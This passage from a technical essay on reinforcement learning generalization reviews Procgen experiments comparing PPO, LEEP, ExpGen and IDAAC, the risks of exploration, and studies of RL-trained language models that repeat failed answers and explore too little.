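Zisselman and colleagues compared the methods on new levels after 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. The random-play column comes from Keshari, who used different held-out levels, so its scores are only roughly comparable. Keshari didn't measure Maze, Jumper or Plunder.

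| Game | Random play | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | – | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | – | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Plunder | – | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

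The most striking row is Heist, where PPO solved fewer new levels than random play, while LEEP solved 45% and ExpGen 74%. In Maze, PPO solved 56% of new mazes, LEEP 66% and ExpGen 83%.

ExpGen's reward-seeking members are standard PPO policies, so they learn the same kind of things about the game as PPO does. ExpGen differs in how it acts when they disagree. Its result in Maze is therefore the closest Procgen has to the clothing experiment, and it came out as the diagnosis predicts. Responding to disagreement with random moves helped much less than using the explorer. The number of policies hardly mattered, with a score of 8.0 for four and 8.2 for ten.

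Extra training data probably doesn't explain ExpGen's advantage over PPO. ExpGen trains eleven networks, so it had far more experience than PPO if each used the full 25 million steps. But PPO's score on new mazes barely changed when Zisselman and colleagues doubled its training. When they rewarded a single policy for both finding cheese and exploring, it beat PPO in Maze, but by less than ExpGen did.

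ExpGen also outperformed PPO on the training levels. In Heist, it raised the training score from 6.1 to 9.4, removing 85% of PPO's failures there and 66% of those on new levels. In Maze, it removed about 56% of failures on training levels and 61% on new ones. Exploration evidently helps an agent that is stuck for any reason, including incomplete training. The absolute gain is larger on new levels because agents get stuck there more often. The scores alone aren't enough to tell how many of the failures on new levels came from uncertainty about the level.

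On BigFish, ExpGen did better than PPO on new levels but scored less than half as much on training levels, the same trade-off that the zookeeper faced. After 50 million steps, PPO scored 14.2 on training levels and 3.8 on new ones, while ExpGen, the more cautious agent, scored about 6.0 on both.

### Where the remedies fail

LEEP scored lower than PPO in 13 of the 16 games. In Miner it did no better than random play, and in StarPilot it scored about an eighth as much as PPO. LEEP hadn't learned these games even on the training levels, so its low scores aren't failures to generalize. Its training scores were 1.9 in Miner, 5.3 in StarPilot and 0.3 in BossFight, against 11.3, 29.0 and 8.0 for PPO.

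Splitting the experience among four policies must slow learning, but it can't fully explain LEEP's low score in Miner. After 50 million steps, or 12.5 million per member, LEEP scored 1.9 on the training levels. Keshari's PPO agents, which were weak by the usual standard, reached 7.48 after 8 million. The penalty is a more likely cause. Ghosh and colleagues tuned its weight on Maze alone, and Zisselman and colleagues kept the recommended settings for games the original paper hadn't tried. Early in training, the members prefer different actions mostly by chance. The combined policy spreads its probability over all those actions, and the penalty pulls each member back toward the combined policy. Running LEEP in Miner with a smaller weight would test this explanation.

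ExpGen didn't damage learning in this way, but its advantage over PPO comes mostly from a few games, and it scored lower than PPO in Plunder and Leaper. Zisselman and colleagues write that ExpGen beats LEEP substantially in every game, but in their table LEEP scored higher in Leaper, 4.4 to 4.0.

The agreement threshold k also differs by game. It is 8 of the 10 policies in Heist, 6 in Maze and 2 in Miner. In StarPilot, FruitBot, BossFight, CoinRun and Leaper it is 1, which is always met, so the explorer never acts. ExpGen's six-point advantage over PPO in StarPilot therefore can't come from exploring at test time. Someone applying the method to a new game would first have to find the right threshold, perhaps by holding back some of the training levels.

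Most of the games in which ExpGen adds little are hard for other reasons. In that study, combining ExpGen with IDAAC, which discourages policies from relying on incidental features of a level, gave the best overall results on Procgen.

### Why did LEEP's gain in Dodgeball disappear?

Ghosh and colleagues reported a clear gain over PPO in Dodgeball, but in the table above LEEP scores slightly less than PPO. The main difference is the length of training. Ghosh and colleagues trained for 50 million steps, and the table shows scores after 25 million. Zisselman and colleagues also list results for the longer training, from eight runs:

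| Dodgeball | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels, 25M steps | 6.4 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| New levels, 25M steps | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Training levels, 50M steps | 8.9 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| New levels, 50M steps | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

After 50 million steps, LEEP regains its advantage, scoring 0.87 points higher than PPO. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.5 for both methods, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. After 25 million steps, each LEEP policy had trained on only about 6 million steps of its own and had learned half as much of the game as PPO, and an agent that can't yet play gains little from handling uncertainty well. In Maze, where LEEP had already mastered the training levels by 25 million steps, it has an advantage at both training lengths.

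When Zisselman and colleagues couldn't reproduce LEEP's results in a game, they used the score its designers had reported, and they don't say which games these were. The 4.6 in their replication may therefore not be independent evidence.

After the longer training, ExpGen scored 3.8 in Dodgeball, barely above PPO's 3.7. Zisselman and colleagues say no method they know of solves the game, and they ask whether it needs a completely different approach. But EDE, the value-based agent that explores during training, scored 13.3 on new Dodgeball levels in the same year. So much of the difficulty seems to lie in learning the game well, and no test-time strategy can replace that.

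### Learning from a blindfolded expert

An agent can also learn to explore by imitating a teacher who explores. A person who can see a whole maze walks straight to the cheese, so a network that copies these routes learns only how to act when the way is already known. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) therefore hid part of the screen from the demonstrators.

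The blindfolded players saw only the mouse's immediate surroundings, so they had to try corridors and back out of dead ends. They took 52 steps per maze on average, compared with 29 for players who saw everything. The recordings still contain the full image, so the network gets the same information whichever players it learns from. The network is recurrent because copying a search requires memory of what the player has already tried.

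| Demonstrations from 100 mazes | Number of demonstrations | Total steps | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who saw the whole maze | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| The same, with more demonstrations | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded players | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

All three networks had the same design, and the scores are averages over ten training runs. The second row shows that the larger number of recorded steps does not explain the improvement. In new mazes, the networks that copied fully informed players scored below the 5 points that an agent can earn without seeing anything, even though those players had played perfectly. The network that copied blindfolded players also scored higher than PPO, which scored 5.6 after training on twice as many mazes.

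The control doesn't show whether blindfolded players' recordings help because they demonstrate a search strategy or because they cover more of each maze. Blindfolded players visit dead ends that informed players never enter, so a network trained on their recordings has already encountered such places when it takes a wrong turn. To isolate the effect of the strategy, researchers could start informed players in the dead ends, which would record the same places without any searching.

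Zisselman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real robot arm that inserts pegs into matching holes. Software masked the hole in the demonstrators' camera images, so they had to find the right angle by feel. The robot trained on a square and a star. Its success rate on two new shapes rose from 20% to 100% for a plus sign and from 17% to 96% for an ellipse. It also improved on the training shapes, from around 70% to 96%. Lighting and small control errors vary between attempts even with familiar shapes, and a robot that has learned to search can correct for them.

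Hiding too much makes the demonstrations worse. In another version, the researchers added random noise to the whole image. A moderate amount raised the robot's success on the plus sign to 96%. With the strongest noise, the human experts succeeded in only 58% of attempts, and the robot's success fell back to 21%.

Zisselman and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the benefit. They prove an upper bound on the student's shortfall that includes a term proportional to √(I/m), where I is the amount of information about the specific task that goes into the expert's choices and m is the number of demonstrated tasks. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. Another term measures how far the expert's own play falls short of the best play. A blindfold can increase this term, but it stays small when all that matters is solving the task eventually. A designer also has to find a suitable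 blindfold for every new domain.

### When exploring is dangerous

Agents lose little by exploring in these experiments. A Maze episode lasts up to 500 steps, while a person who can see the maze needs about 29 to finish, and nothing in the maze can hurt the mouse. An agent that misses the hole with the peg can try again.

Even a small risk of a serious accident can make exploring worse than committing. In new mazes, PPO succeeds 56% of the time and ExpGen 83%. Suppose that exploring carries a probability f of an accident that rules out success and does harm equal to L times the value of the cheese. Exploring is then worth 0.83(1 − f) − fL, and committing is worth 0.56. If an accident only ends the episode (L = 0), exploring is better as long as f is below about a third. If the harm is 100 times the value of the cheese, f must be below 0.27%, which over 50 exploratory steps is a risk of roughly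 1 in 19,000 per step.

Zisselman and colleagues chose thresholds that partly fit this reasoning. They switched exploration off in FruitBot and BossFight, the two games in which Keshari found that even the randomness of sampled actions lowers the score. BigFish is a counterexample, because ExpGen explores readily there even though larger fish can eat the player.

ExpGen's explorer does learn one kind of caution. It avoids whatever ends an episode, because that also ends its reward. In many games this protects the player, but it also makes the explorer avoid the cheese, so the other policies have to take it. This caution wouldn't extend to harm that leaves the episode running. A household robot trained this way would have no incentive to avoid breaking a vase, and might even be rewarded for breaking it because the scene would look new.

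Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong action can be disastrous in some domains. They suggest, but didn't test, adding an ensemble that estimates how much better or worse each action is than the policy's usual behavior, so that the agent can rule out actions the ensemble rates as harmful. This would require examples of harm in training, because networks trained without examples of a hazard have no basis for giving low ratings to actions that lead to it.

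Agreement can be misleading too. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, uses disagreement among networks that predict the car's next observation. If another vehicle is out of sight, the visible scene may be easy to predict, so the networks can agree even though none of them accounts for that vehicle. An agent that explores only when its ensemble disagrees would keep driving instead of exploring.

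When the agent is unsure, it could also plan or choose a safe action instead of exploring. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026), a small language model makes a plan when the reinforcement learning policy is uncertain about its next action. The system measures this uncertainty by running the policy network several times with random parts switched off. A plan can account for dangers that an exploring agent would discover only by trying, if the planner knows about them. Where a single mistake is unacceptable, the safer choice may be an action like "stay" in the two-switch game, which gives up some reward in every possible world but never risks disaster.

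## How much of the generalization gap has other causes?

ExpGen improves on PPO by changing what an agent does when it is unsure. Other methods also improve on PPO, sometimes by more than ExpGen does, without accounting for uncertainty. They change what the network learns from the image, how the network is built or how it trains.

### Misleading visual details

A Procgen level's background and colors usually don't affect which action is right, but they can identify the level. With 200 training levels, a network can learn to associate an action with a particular background, and that association is useless on a new level. Data augmentation, a common remedy, randomly alters the training images, for example by cropping them or changing their colors, and the network learns to respond to the altered image as it does to the original.

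*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) identified another reason why networks memorize levels. When the input is an image, PPO's policy usually shares most of its network with the critic, which predicts future return. This can be a problem in Ninja, a Procgen game in which the player earns 10 points for reaching a goal to the right. Two levels may start with equivalent scenes that both call for moving right, but a PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward is worth 7.9 at the start of the short level and 6.1 at the start of the long one.

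The opening scene doesn't show how long the level is, so to predict both returns correctly, the critic has to recognize the level, perhaps by its black or blue background. The policy uses the same features, so it can come to depend on the background too. Memorizing levels reduces the critic's error less at a discount factor of 0.999, which many Procgen studies use, because the two returns are then 9.8 and 9.5.

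Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of Maze and Plunder. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, but their critics were less accurate at the end of training. This fits the explanation that sharing a network between the policy and critic harms generalization, but it is weak evidence, because more levels also give the policy more to learn from and the critic more to memorize. Both trends could therefore appear even if sharing a network did no harm.

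Their algorithm, IDAAC (invariant decoupled advantage actor-critic), gives the critic its own network. Separation alone doesn't work because the policy network learns poorly without the training signal from predicting returns. IDAAC therefore trains the policy network to predict advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's usual behavior. Moving right in Ninja has a similar advantage whether the goal is 24 or 50 steps away. IDAAC also trains another network to predict, from the policy network's features, which of two screens came earlier in an episode. The policy network learns features that make this prediction impossible, so they can't encode how much of the level remains.

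Averaged over all 16 games, IDAAC scored 164 on new levels and UCB-DrAC, a leading augmentation method, scored 140, on a scale where PPO scores 100. Without the screen-order training, IDAAC still scored 162, so nearly all the gain came from the other changes. Raileanu and Fergus also tested a version that had a separate critic but whose policy network still predicted returns. In the four games they tried, it did worse on new levels than the version that predicted advantages. This comparison is better evidence than the trend across training sets, because both versions had a separate critic and differed in what the policy network had to predict.

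### Why do the gains differ so much between games?

Zisselman and colleagues compared IDAAC with PPO and ExpGen after training each on 200 levels. They also built a version of ExpGen that trains its reward-seeking policies with IDAAC instead of PPO.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | IDAAC, training levels | IDAAC, new levels | ExpGen with PPO, new levels | ExpGen with IDAAC, new levels |
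|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 9.4 | 7.8 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

In BigFish, IDAAC scored 18.5 on new levels, compared with 2.9 for PPO and 6.0 for PPO-based ExpGen. Adding ExpGen's exploration to IDAAC made no difference. In Maze, IDAAC scored 5.6, the same as PPO, and adding exploration raised its score to 7.8. BigFish agents may therefore fail because of perception, and Maze agents because they commit to an uncertain route. This is plausible because a BigFish player should eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones whatever their colors, but no such rule gives the right turn in a maze.

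The training scores make the conclusion much less certain. In BigFish, IDAAC more than doubled PPO's score on the training levels, so a large part of its advantage came from learning the game better, although the generalization gap also shrank from 6.0 to 3.3. In Plunder, PPO's gap was only 1.6, so IDAAC's threefold improvement had little to do with generalization. In Maze, IDAAC solved only 64% of the training levels, while PPO solved 91%. Because IDAAC hadn't learned the training mazes well, its results are a poor test of whether better perception would help in new ones.

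EDE, which explores more during training, scored even higher than IDAAC on new BigFish levels, so a large improvement in that game can evidently come from more than one source.

### Changing the network

Most Procgen agents use a network called Impala, which turns the image into a stack of small grids, each recording where on the screen some feature appears. A common version produces 64 grids of 8 by 8 cells. The network then lists all 4,096 values and connects each one to the next layer. These connections make up 73% of its 1.44 million parameters.

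In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) replaced each grid with its average, leaving 64 values and 0.41 million parameters. They got the idea from a programming mistake that had removed nearly all of those connections without reducing the agent's performance much. Across all 16 games, the largest network with averaging scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest without it, and had 35% fewer parameters.

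Averaging discards information about where things are on the screen. To test whether this mattered, the researchers shifted all the fish in BigFish images together by up to eight pixels. The fish kept their positions relative to each other, so the best action should rarely change. The original network's action probabilities changed considerably, much more than the new network's. The gains from averaging were also largest in games where the player moves around the screen instead of staying in the center. Both results suggest that standard agents memorize absolute positions. But averaging also helped agents that trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so some of its benefit comes from better learning.

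A narrower network can have a similar effect. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the output of Impala's image-processing part from 256 numbers to 50. Scores fell on the training levels and rose on new ones, as one would expect if the network had been using the extra capacity to memorize.

Larger networks often generalize better. Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of features per layer in the Impala network, and both changes improved scores on new levels. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) combined a wider network with an input of the last 16 frames instead of one. The network detected patterns across time as well as space. The average normalized score on new levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64.

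That result doesn't isolate the effect of network size. Sixteen frames of input act as a short-term memory, which epistemic POMDP theory also recommends. The base algorithm, VSOP, explores by sampling from an approximate posterior over its network's parameters, so it already partly accounts for uncertainty. When Jesson and Jiang gave PPO eight frames and the same kind of network, it didn't improve overall and got worse in some games. They suspect that PPO collects repetitive data, which a more powerful network only memorizes, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

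### Training that stalls

An agent can also do badly because its training stopped working. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and adjusting the policy to it. Beukman and colleagues argue that if the adjustments are too large given how noisy each batch is, the policy keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it. They tested this on a walking task with 512 simulated robot bodies. They took an agent that had stopped improving and limited how far its policy could move. It started learning again at once and caught up with agents trained under that limit from the start, so its network had been capable of learning more.

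Beukman and colleagues then applied this to Kinetix, a collection of generated physics puzzles. Standard PPO stopped improving within 10 billion steps, while a version with over a million parallel environments was still improving at a trillion. However, nearly every parallel environment runs a different puzzle, so the second agent also trained on more varied data. They acknowledge that this may partly explain its success.

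Another possible cause is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning from new data. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested three ways of changing the levels CoinRun agents trained on partway through training. In all three, networks that continued from their earlier training did significantly worse than networks that started afresh. Normalizing the signals inside the network helped, as did pulling its parameters back toward their initial values, but resetting only the last layer wasn't enough. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write that many measurements correlate with the problem but that its causes "have not been clearly identified".

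Although stalled training is a good explanation for low scores, it doesn't explain a large generalization gap well, because it should also hold back performance on training levels. In Keshari's longer Heist runs, the agents improved greatly on their training levels but not at all on new ones. An optimization problem could still contribute indirectly, for example if an agent memorizes its early experience and can't later replace what it memorized with more general behavior.

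### Too few levels

The most reliable way to close the gap is to train on more levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in every Procgen game, for 200 million steps each. Agents with small training sets overfitted strongly in almost all games, and scores on new levels rose as the sets grew. Past a certain size, scores on the training levels often rose too. This rarely happens in supervised learning, where a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set works as a curriculum, because what the agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

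These results fit both explanations of the gap. More levels could help with perception, because a given background no longer predicts the right action, or with unrecognized uncertainty, because the extra evidence rules out more of the possible environments. PPO ignores uncertainty however many levels it has, but this does little harm to its performance once little uncertainty is left. Where levels are easy to generate, a designer may therefore be better off producing thousands more than building an agent that accounts for uncertainty.

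### Does better perception make the uncertainty irrelevant?

The zookeeper robot example shows how the two explanations are related. Suppose the robot reads a share q of new maps correctly. If it trusts every reading instead of peeking in the zoos whose maps it misreads, it loses 0.95(1 − q), which is 0.19 when q is 0.8 and about 0.02 when q is 0.98.

In the epistemic POMDP, better perception narrows the posterior, but the agent's objective is still the average return over the environments that remain possible. An agent with excellent vision can ignore this objective and lose little return, as long as its rare mistakes are less harmful than those in the one-switch game.

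This also means the gap can't be divided into separate perceptual and uncertainty shares. If the clothing agent misreads 20% of new pictures, perfect recognition would eliminate all its wrong guesses, while trying a different label after each miss would eliminate 55% to 95% of them. These shares add up to more than 100% because both repairs would prevent many of the same wrong guesses. It is more useful to measure how much each repair helps alone and how much it adds once the other is in place.

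### Experiments that could separate the causes

Maze would suit that measurement. Researchers could train one group of agents on images and another on an exact list of the positions of the walls, mouse and cheese, using the same 200 levels for both. If the second group had a smaller generalization gap, the difference would be the benefit of perfect perception. Researchers could then test each group with and without ExpGen's exploration. If perception explains the whole gap, agents with the exact list should do as well in new mazes as in old ones, and exploration should not help them. If these agents still fail in new mazes but recover by exploring, they must be unsure of the route despite having the exact layout.

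In the closest existing experiment, Trumpp and colleagues rebuilt Procgen to draw the same levels at different resolutions without showing more of the scene. They trained PPO on 200 levels with images from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels. With their widest averaging network, raising the resolution from lowest to highest cut the gap in normalized score by roughly a quarter, from about 0.30 to 0.23, while training scores barely changed.

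Sharper images raised scores on new levels in Maze and Heist as well as in games with small moving targets, such as Dodgeball. This is another reason not to assume that mazes are free of perceptual problems. The gains were smaller with unlimited training levels. The original Impala network improved little with the sharper images and eventually did worse with them, so the benefit depends on the network's design.

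The remaining 0.23 doesn't measure unrecognized uncertainty, because a network trained on 200 levels can misread sharp images too. The coarse images also leave out information. In BigFish, for example, it is hard to tell at low resolution which way the player's fish is facing, and more training can't restore detail that the image lacks.

Visual details can't explain the gap in some experiments. One is the five-by-five grid, though the agent there failed only because it had explored too little. Misleading colors also can't explain the failures in the hidden-wall maze of Zisselman and colleagues or in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which changes the physics of simulated robots and not their appearance. But the maze agent couldn't see the walls, and the robots received no information about the change in physics. Observations could have included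 this information, so neither result shows how an agent would do in a new environment if it received the complete state.

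## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning fail in the same way?

A language model that gets a new mathematics problem wrong is in much the same position as the zookeeper robot with an unfamiliar map. The problem contains everything needed to work out the answer, but the model can't tell which of several plausible answers is right.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then often use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. In a common version, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Some developers train the model on these rewards with PPO, while others use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to the same problem and makes the better-than-average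 ones more probable.

Either way, the episode ends with the first answer, so the model earns no reward for having a second one ready if a user replies "try again". The parallel with the clothing task isn't exact, because that agent had mastered its training pictures, while language models often still fail many of their training problems. They can also revise their reasoning before answering, and training rewards this when it leads to the right answer.

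### Repeated answers after a failure

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a reward for a single answer. They then gave it five attempts at each held-out problem. In about 70% of the cases where it failed all five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

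They also compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, and the share of distinct answers fell in every pair. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, from 57.6% to 51.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training algorithms also differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of model size.

A model might repeat itself because its training objective gave no reward for recovering from a failure. It might put nearly all its probability on one answer, so that even independent samples agree. Or it might make poor use of the feedback in its input. These explanations can overlap, since rewarding only first answers may narrow the model's distribution and give it no practice using feedback.

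The 70% figure can't distinguish between them, because a model that ignored the conversation and had a 93% chance of giving the same wrong answer at every turn would also give it five times in a row in about 70% of cases (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70).

Liu and colleagues next trained models over five turns. The models saw their earlier answers, each followed by a message such as "try again". In one version, a correct answer at turn n earned a reward of 0.5ⁿ, and a penalty grew with the share of repeated answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that models solved within five attempts. All the reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, so the other three tests measure transfer.

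| Test | Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on single answers | Trained over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out mathematics | 3 billion | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3 billion | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3 billion | 51.6 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| GPQA | 7 billion | 62.5 | 50.8 | 56.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 7 billion | 64.1 | 52.3 | 58.8 |

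Training over five turns did better than training on single answers in every row. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on single answers lowered its score by almost 12 points on each of the two transfer tests, and training over five turns avoided only about half of that loss.

GPQA questions normally have four options, so five random guesses include the right one 76% of the time. An agent that eliminates each wrong option after trying it always finds the right one by the fourth guess. Every GPQA score in the table is below 76%, so even the models trained over five turns were far from reliably eliminating wrong options.

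Some of the improvement may come from the feedback. In the main comparison, the single-answer model drew its five attempts independently, while the other model could use its earlier failures. When Liu and colleagues compared five-turn training with and without an explicit feedback message, the message raised peak performance by more than 8%, so the models had learned to make some use of it.

### Does training narrow the range of solutions?

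Researchers can measure narrowing without feedback by sampling many independent answers to a problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 5% of the problems on average and the second solves 54%. With 128 attempts, the first solves nearly all of them, while the second solves only 60%.

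*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one within 128 attempts. Tests in programming and visual reasoning gave similar results.

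Lucky guesses could inflate such scores, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The original model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems.

In a separate experiment, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. Unlike the zookeeper's failure, the narrowing therefore doesn't depend on meeting new problems. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the original's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the original at large k, evidently because some solutions had become too rare for added randomness to recover.

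*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, a reply from October 2025, argues that early training favors answers that already work and may narrow the range, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it. A survey from February 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a consensus that the result depends on the starting model. If that model already solves a type of problem, reinforcement learning mostly makes success more reliable. New behavior may appear on problems at the edge of its ability. If it never produces a correct answer, it has no reward to learn from.

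The objective can also reward variety directly. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scored sets of answers on their accuracy as a group and the variety of their reasoning strategies. This kept the answers more varied and improved pass@k across several reasoning benchmarks, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers.

### How much does the failed answer itself contribute?

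*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to separating a narrow distribution of answers from poor use of feedback. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct without changing their parameters. After a wrong answer, they gave the model that answer with feedback, asked it to correct the answer, and counted how often it repeated the same error. They also sampled 24 independent answers to each problem to measure how common that error was without an earlier answer in the input.

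| Model and test | Same error after feedback | Same error in independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen, contest programming (LiveCodeBench) | 41.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen, short programs (MBPP+) | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| Olmo, mathematics | 56.0% | 21.0% |
| Olmo, contest programming | 27.4% | 9.7% |
| Olmo, short programs | 36.4% | 38.2% |

In five of the six rows, the model repeated the error more often than expected from its independent answers, and in mathematics about three times as often. If a narrow distribution of answers fully explained the repetition, the two columns would match, so having the failed answer in the input made the same error more likely.

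Feedback reduced the average rate at which the models repeated the error from 62.8% to 35.9%, with each problem weighted equally. The reduction was about 12 percentage points in mathematics, where the models learned only that the answer was wrong, and 19 to 46 points in programming, where the feedback included the failed tests. When Chen and colleagues kept the feedback but removed the failed mathematics answer from the input, Qwen's repeat rate fell from 51.6% to 12.4%, and the share of its next answers that were correct rose from 30.9% to 53.0%.

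Seeing an action fail can make language models more likely to repeat it, even without reinforcement learning on the task. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small instruction-tuned models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulation where they had to call software tools. None of the models' most probable outputs exactly matched the failing call before the failure, but 19% did once the input included that call and its error message. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't solve the problem, but replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed most of the effect. An October follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), left open how reinforcement learning changes the effect.

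A model that changes its answer isn't necessarily using the feedback well. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, even when it was right. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Counting distinct answers would have made these changes look like useful exploration.

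Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix an early mistake either. *TuringSpace* (November 2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on interactive visual puzzles. When a model formed a wrong belief early in an attempt, its reasoning included at least one doubt about that belief in 89.4% of attempts, but the model abandoned the belief in only 7.5%.

The 2026 measurements of exact repetition cover open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues switched off Qwen's extended reasoning mode. So these measurements are poor evidence of how often the leading models of December 2026 repeat a failed answer.

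### Training agents over several attempts

Language models can also explore too little even before any reinforcement learning on a task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models 50 presses on a set of buttons with unknown average payoffs. The 27-billion-parameter model tried an average of 65% of the buttons when there were 10 and 45% when there were 20. Within about ten presses, it had mostly settled on the best button it had found so far.

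Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this. When asked to use a standard exploration formula, the same model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. But even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried.

Reinforcement learning made the 2-billion-parameter model explore more. The share of buttons it tried fell at first, but ended 12 points higher than it started. With an extra reward for untried buttons, the share rose further, from about 50% to 70%. This fits the argument about objectives, because the reward covered all 50 presses and the earlier results stayed in the input, so trying a new button could lead to more reward later in the same episode. The experiment doesn't measure a generalization gap.

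In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) apply this to whole attempts with a method called LaMer. They trained Qwen3-4B on up to three attempts at each task, all from the same starting position. After a failure, the agent wrote a reflection for its next attempt. Earlier attempts also received credit for later successes, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. The comparison agent trained on the same number of attempts but received credit for each one separately. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the best standard algorithm.

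| Task | Standard, first attempt | Standard, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Of the tasks each agent failed on the first attempt, the standard agent solved only 4–7% in two more tries, while LaMer solved 23–66%. LaMer succeeded somewhat less often on the first attempt in MineSweeper and Webshop, much as peeking makes the zookeeper do slightly worse in familiar zoos. The theory applies most clearly to Sokoban because the agent can see the whole board. The untrained model also recovered from fewer than 7% of its failures, so this weakness existed before standard training, which didn't fix it.

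LaMer agents also did better on unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, agents were trained on four kinds of chore and then tested on two new ones. LaMer agents solved 81.0% of the chores that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for agents with standard training.

LaMer's performance also depended on what it kept from earlier attempts. In Sokoban, it solved 56.4% of puzzles within three attempts when it kept only its reflections, but 34.8% when it kept only the record of its moves, which was worse than the standard agent. Keeping only reflections also worked best in the other two tasks. This fits the evidence that a failed answer in the input makes a model more likely to repeat it, though reflections are also shorter and easier to use, which could also explain the result.

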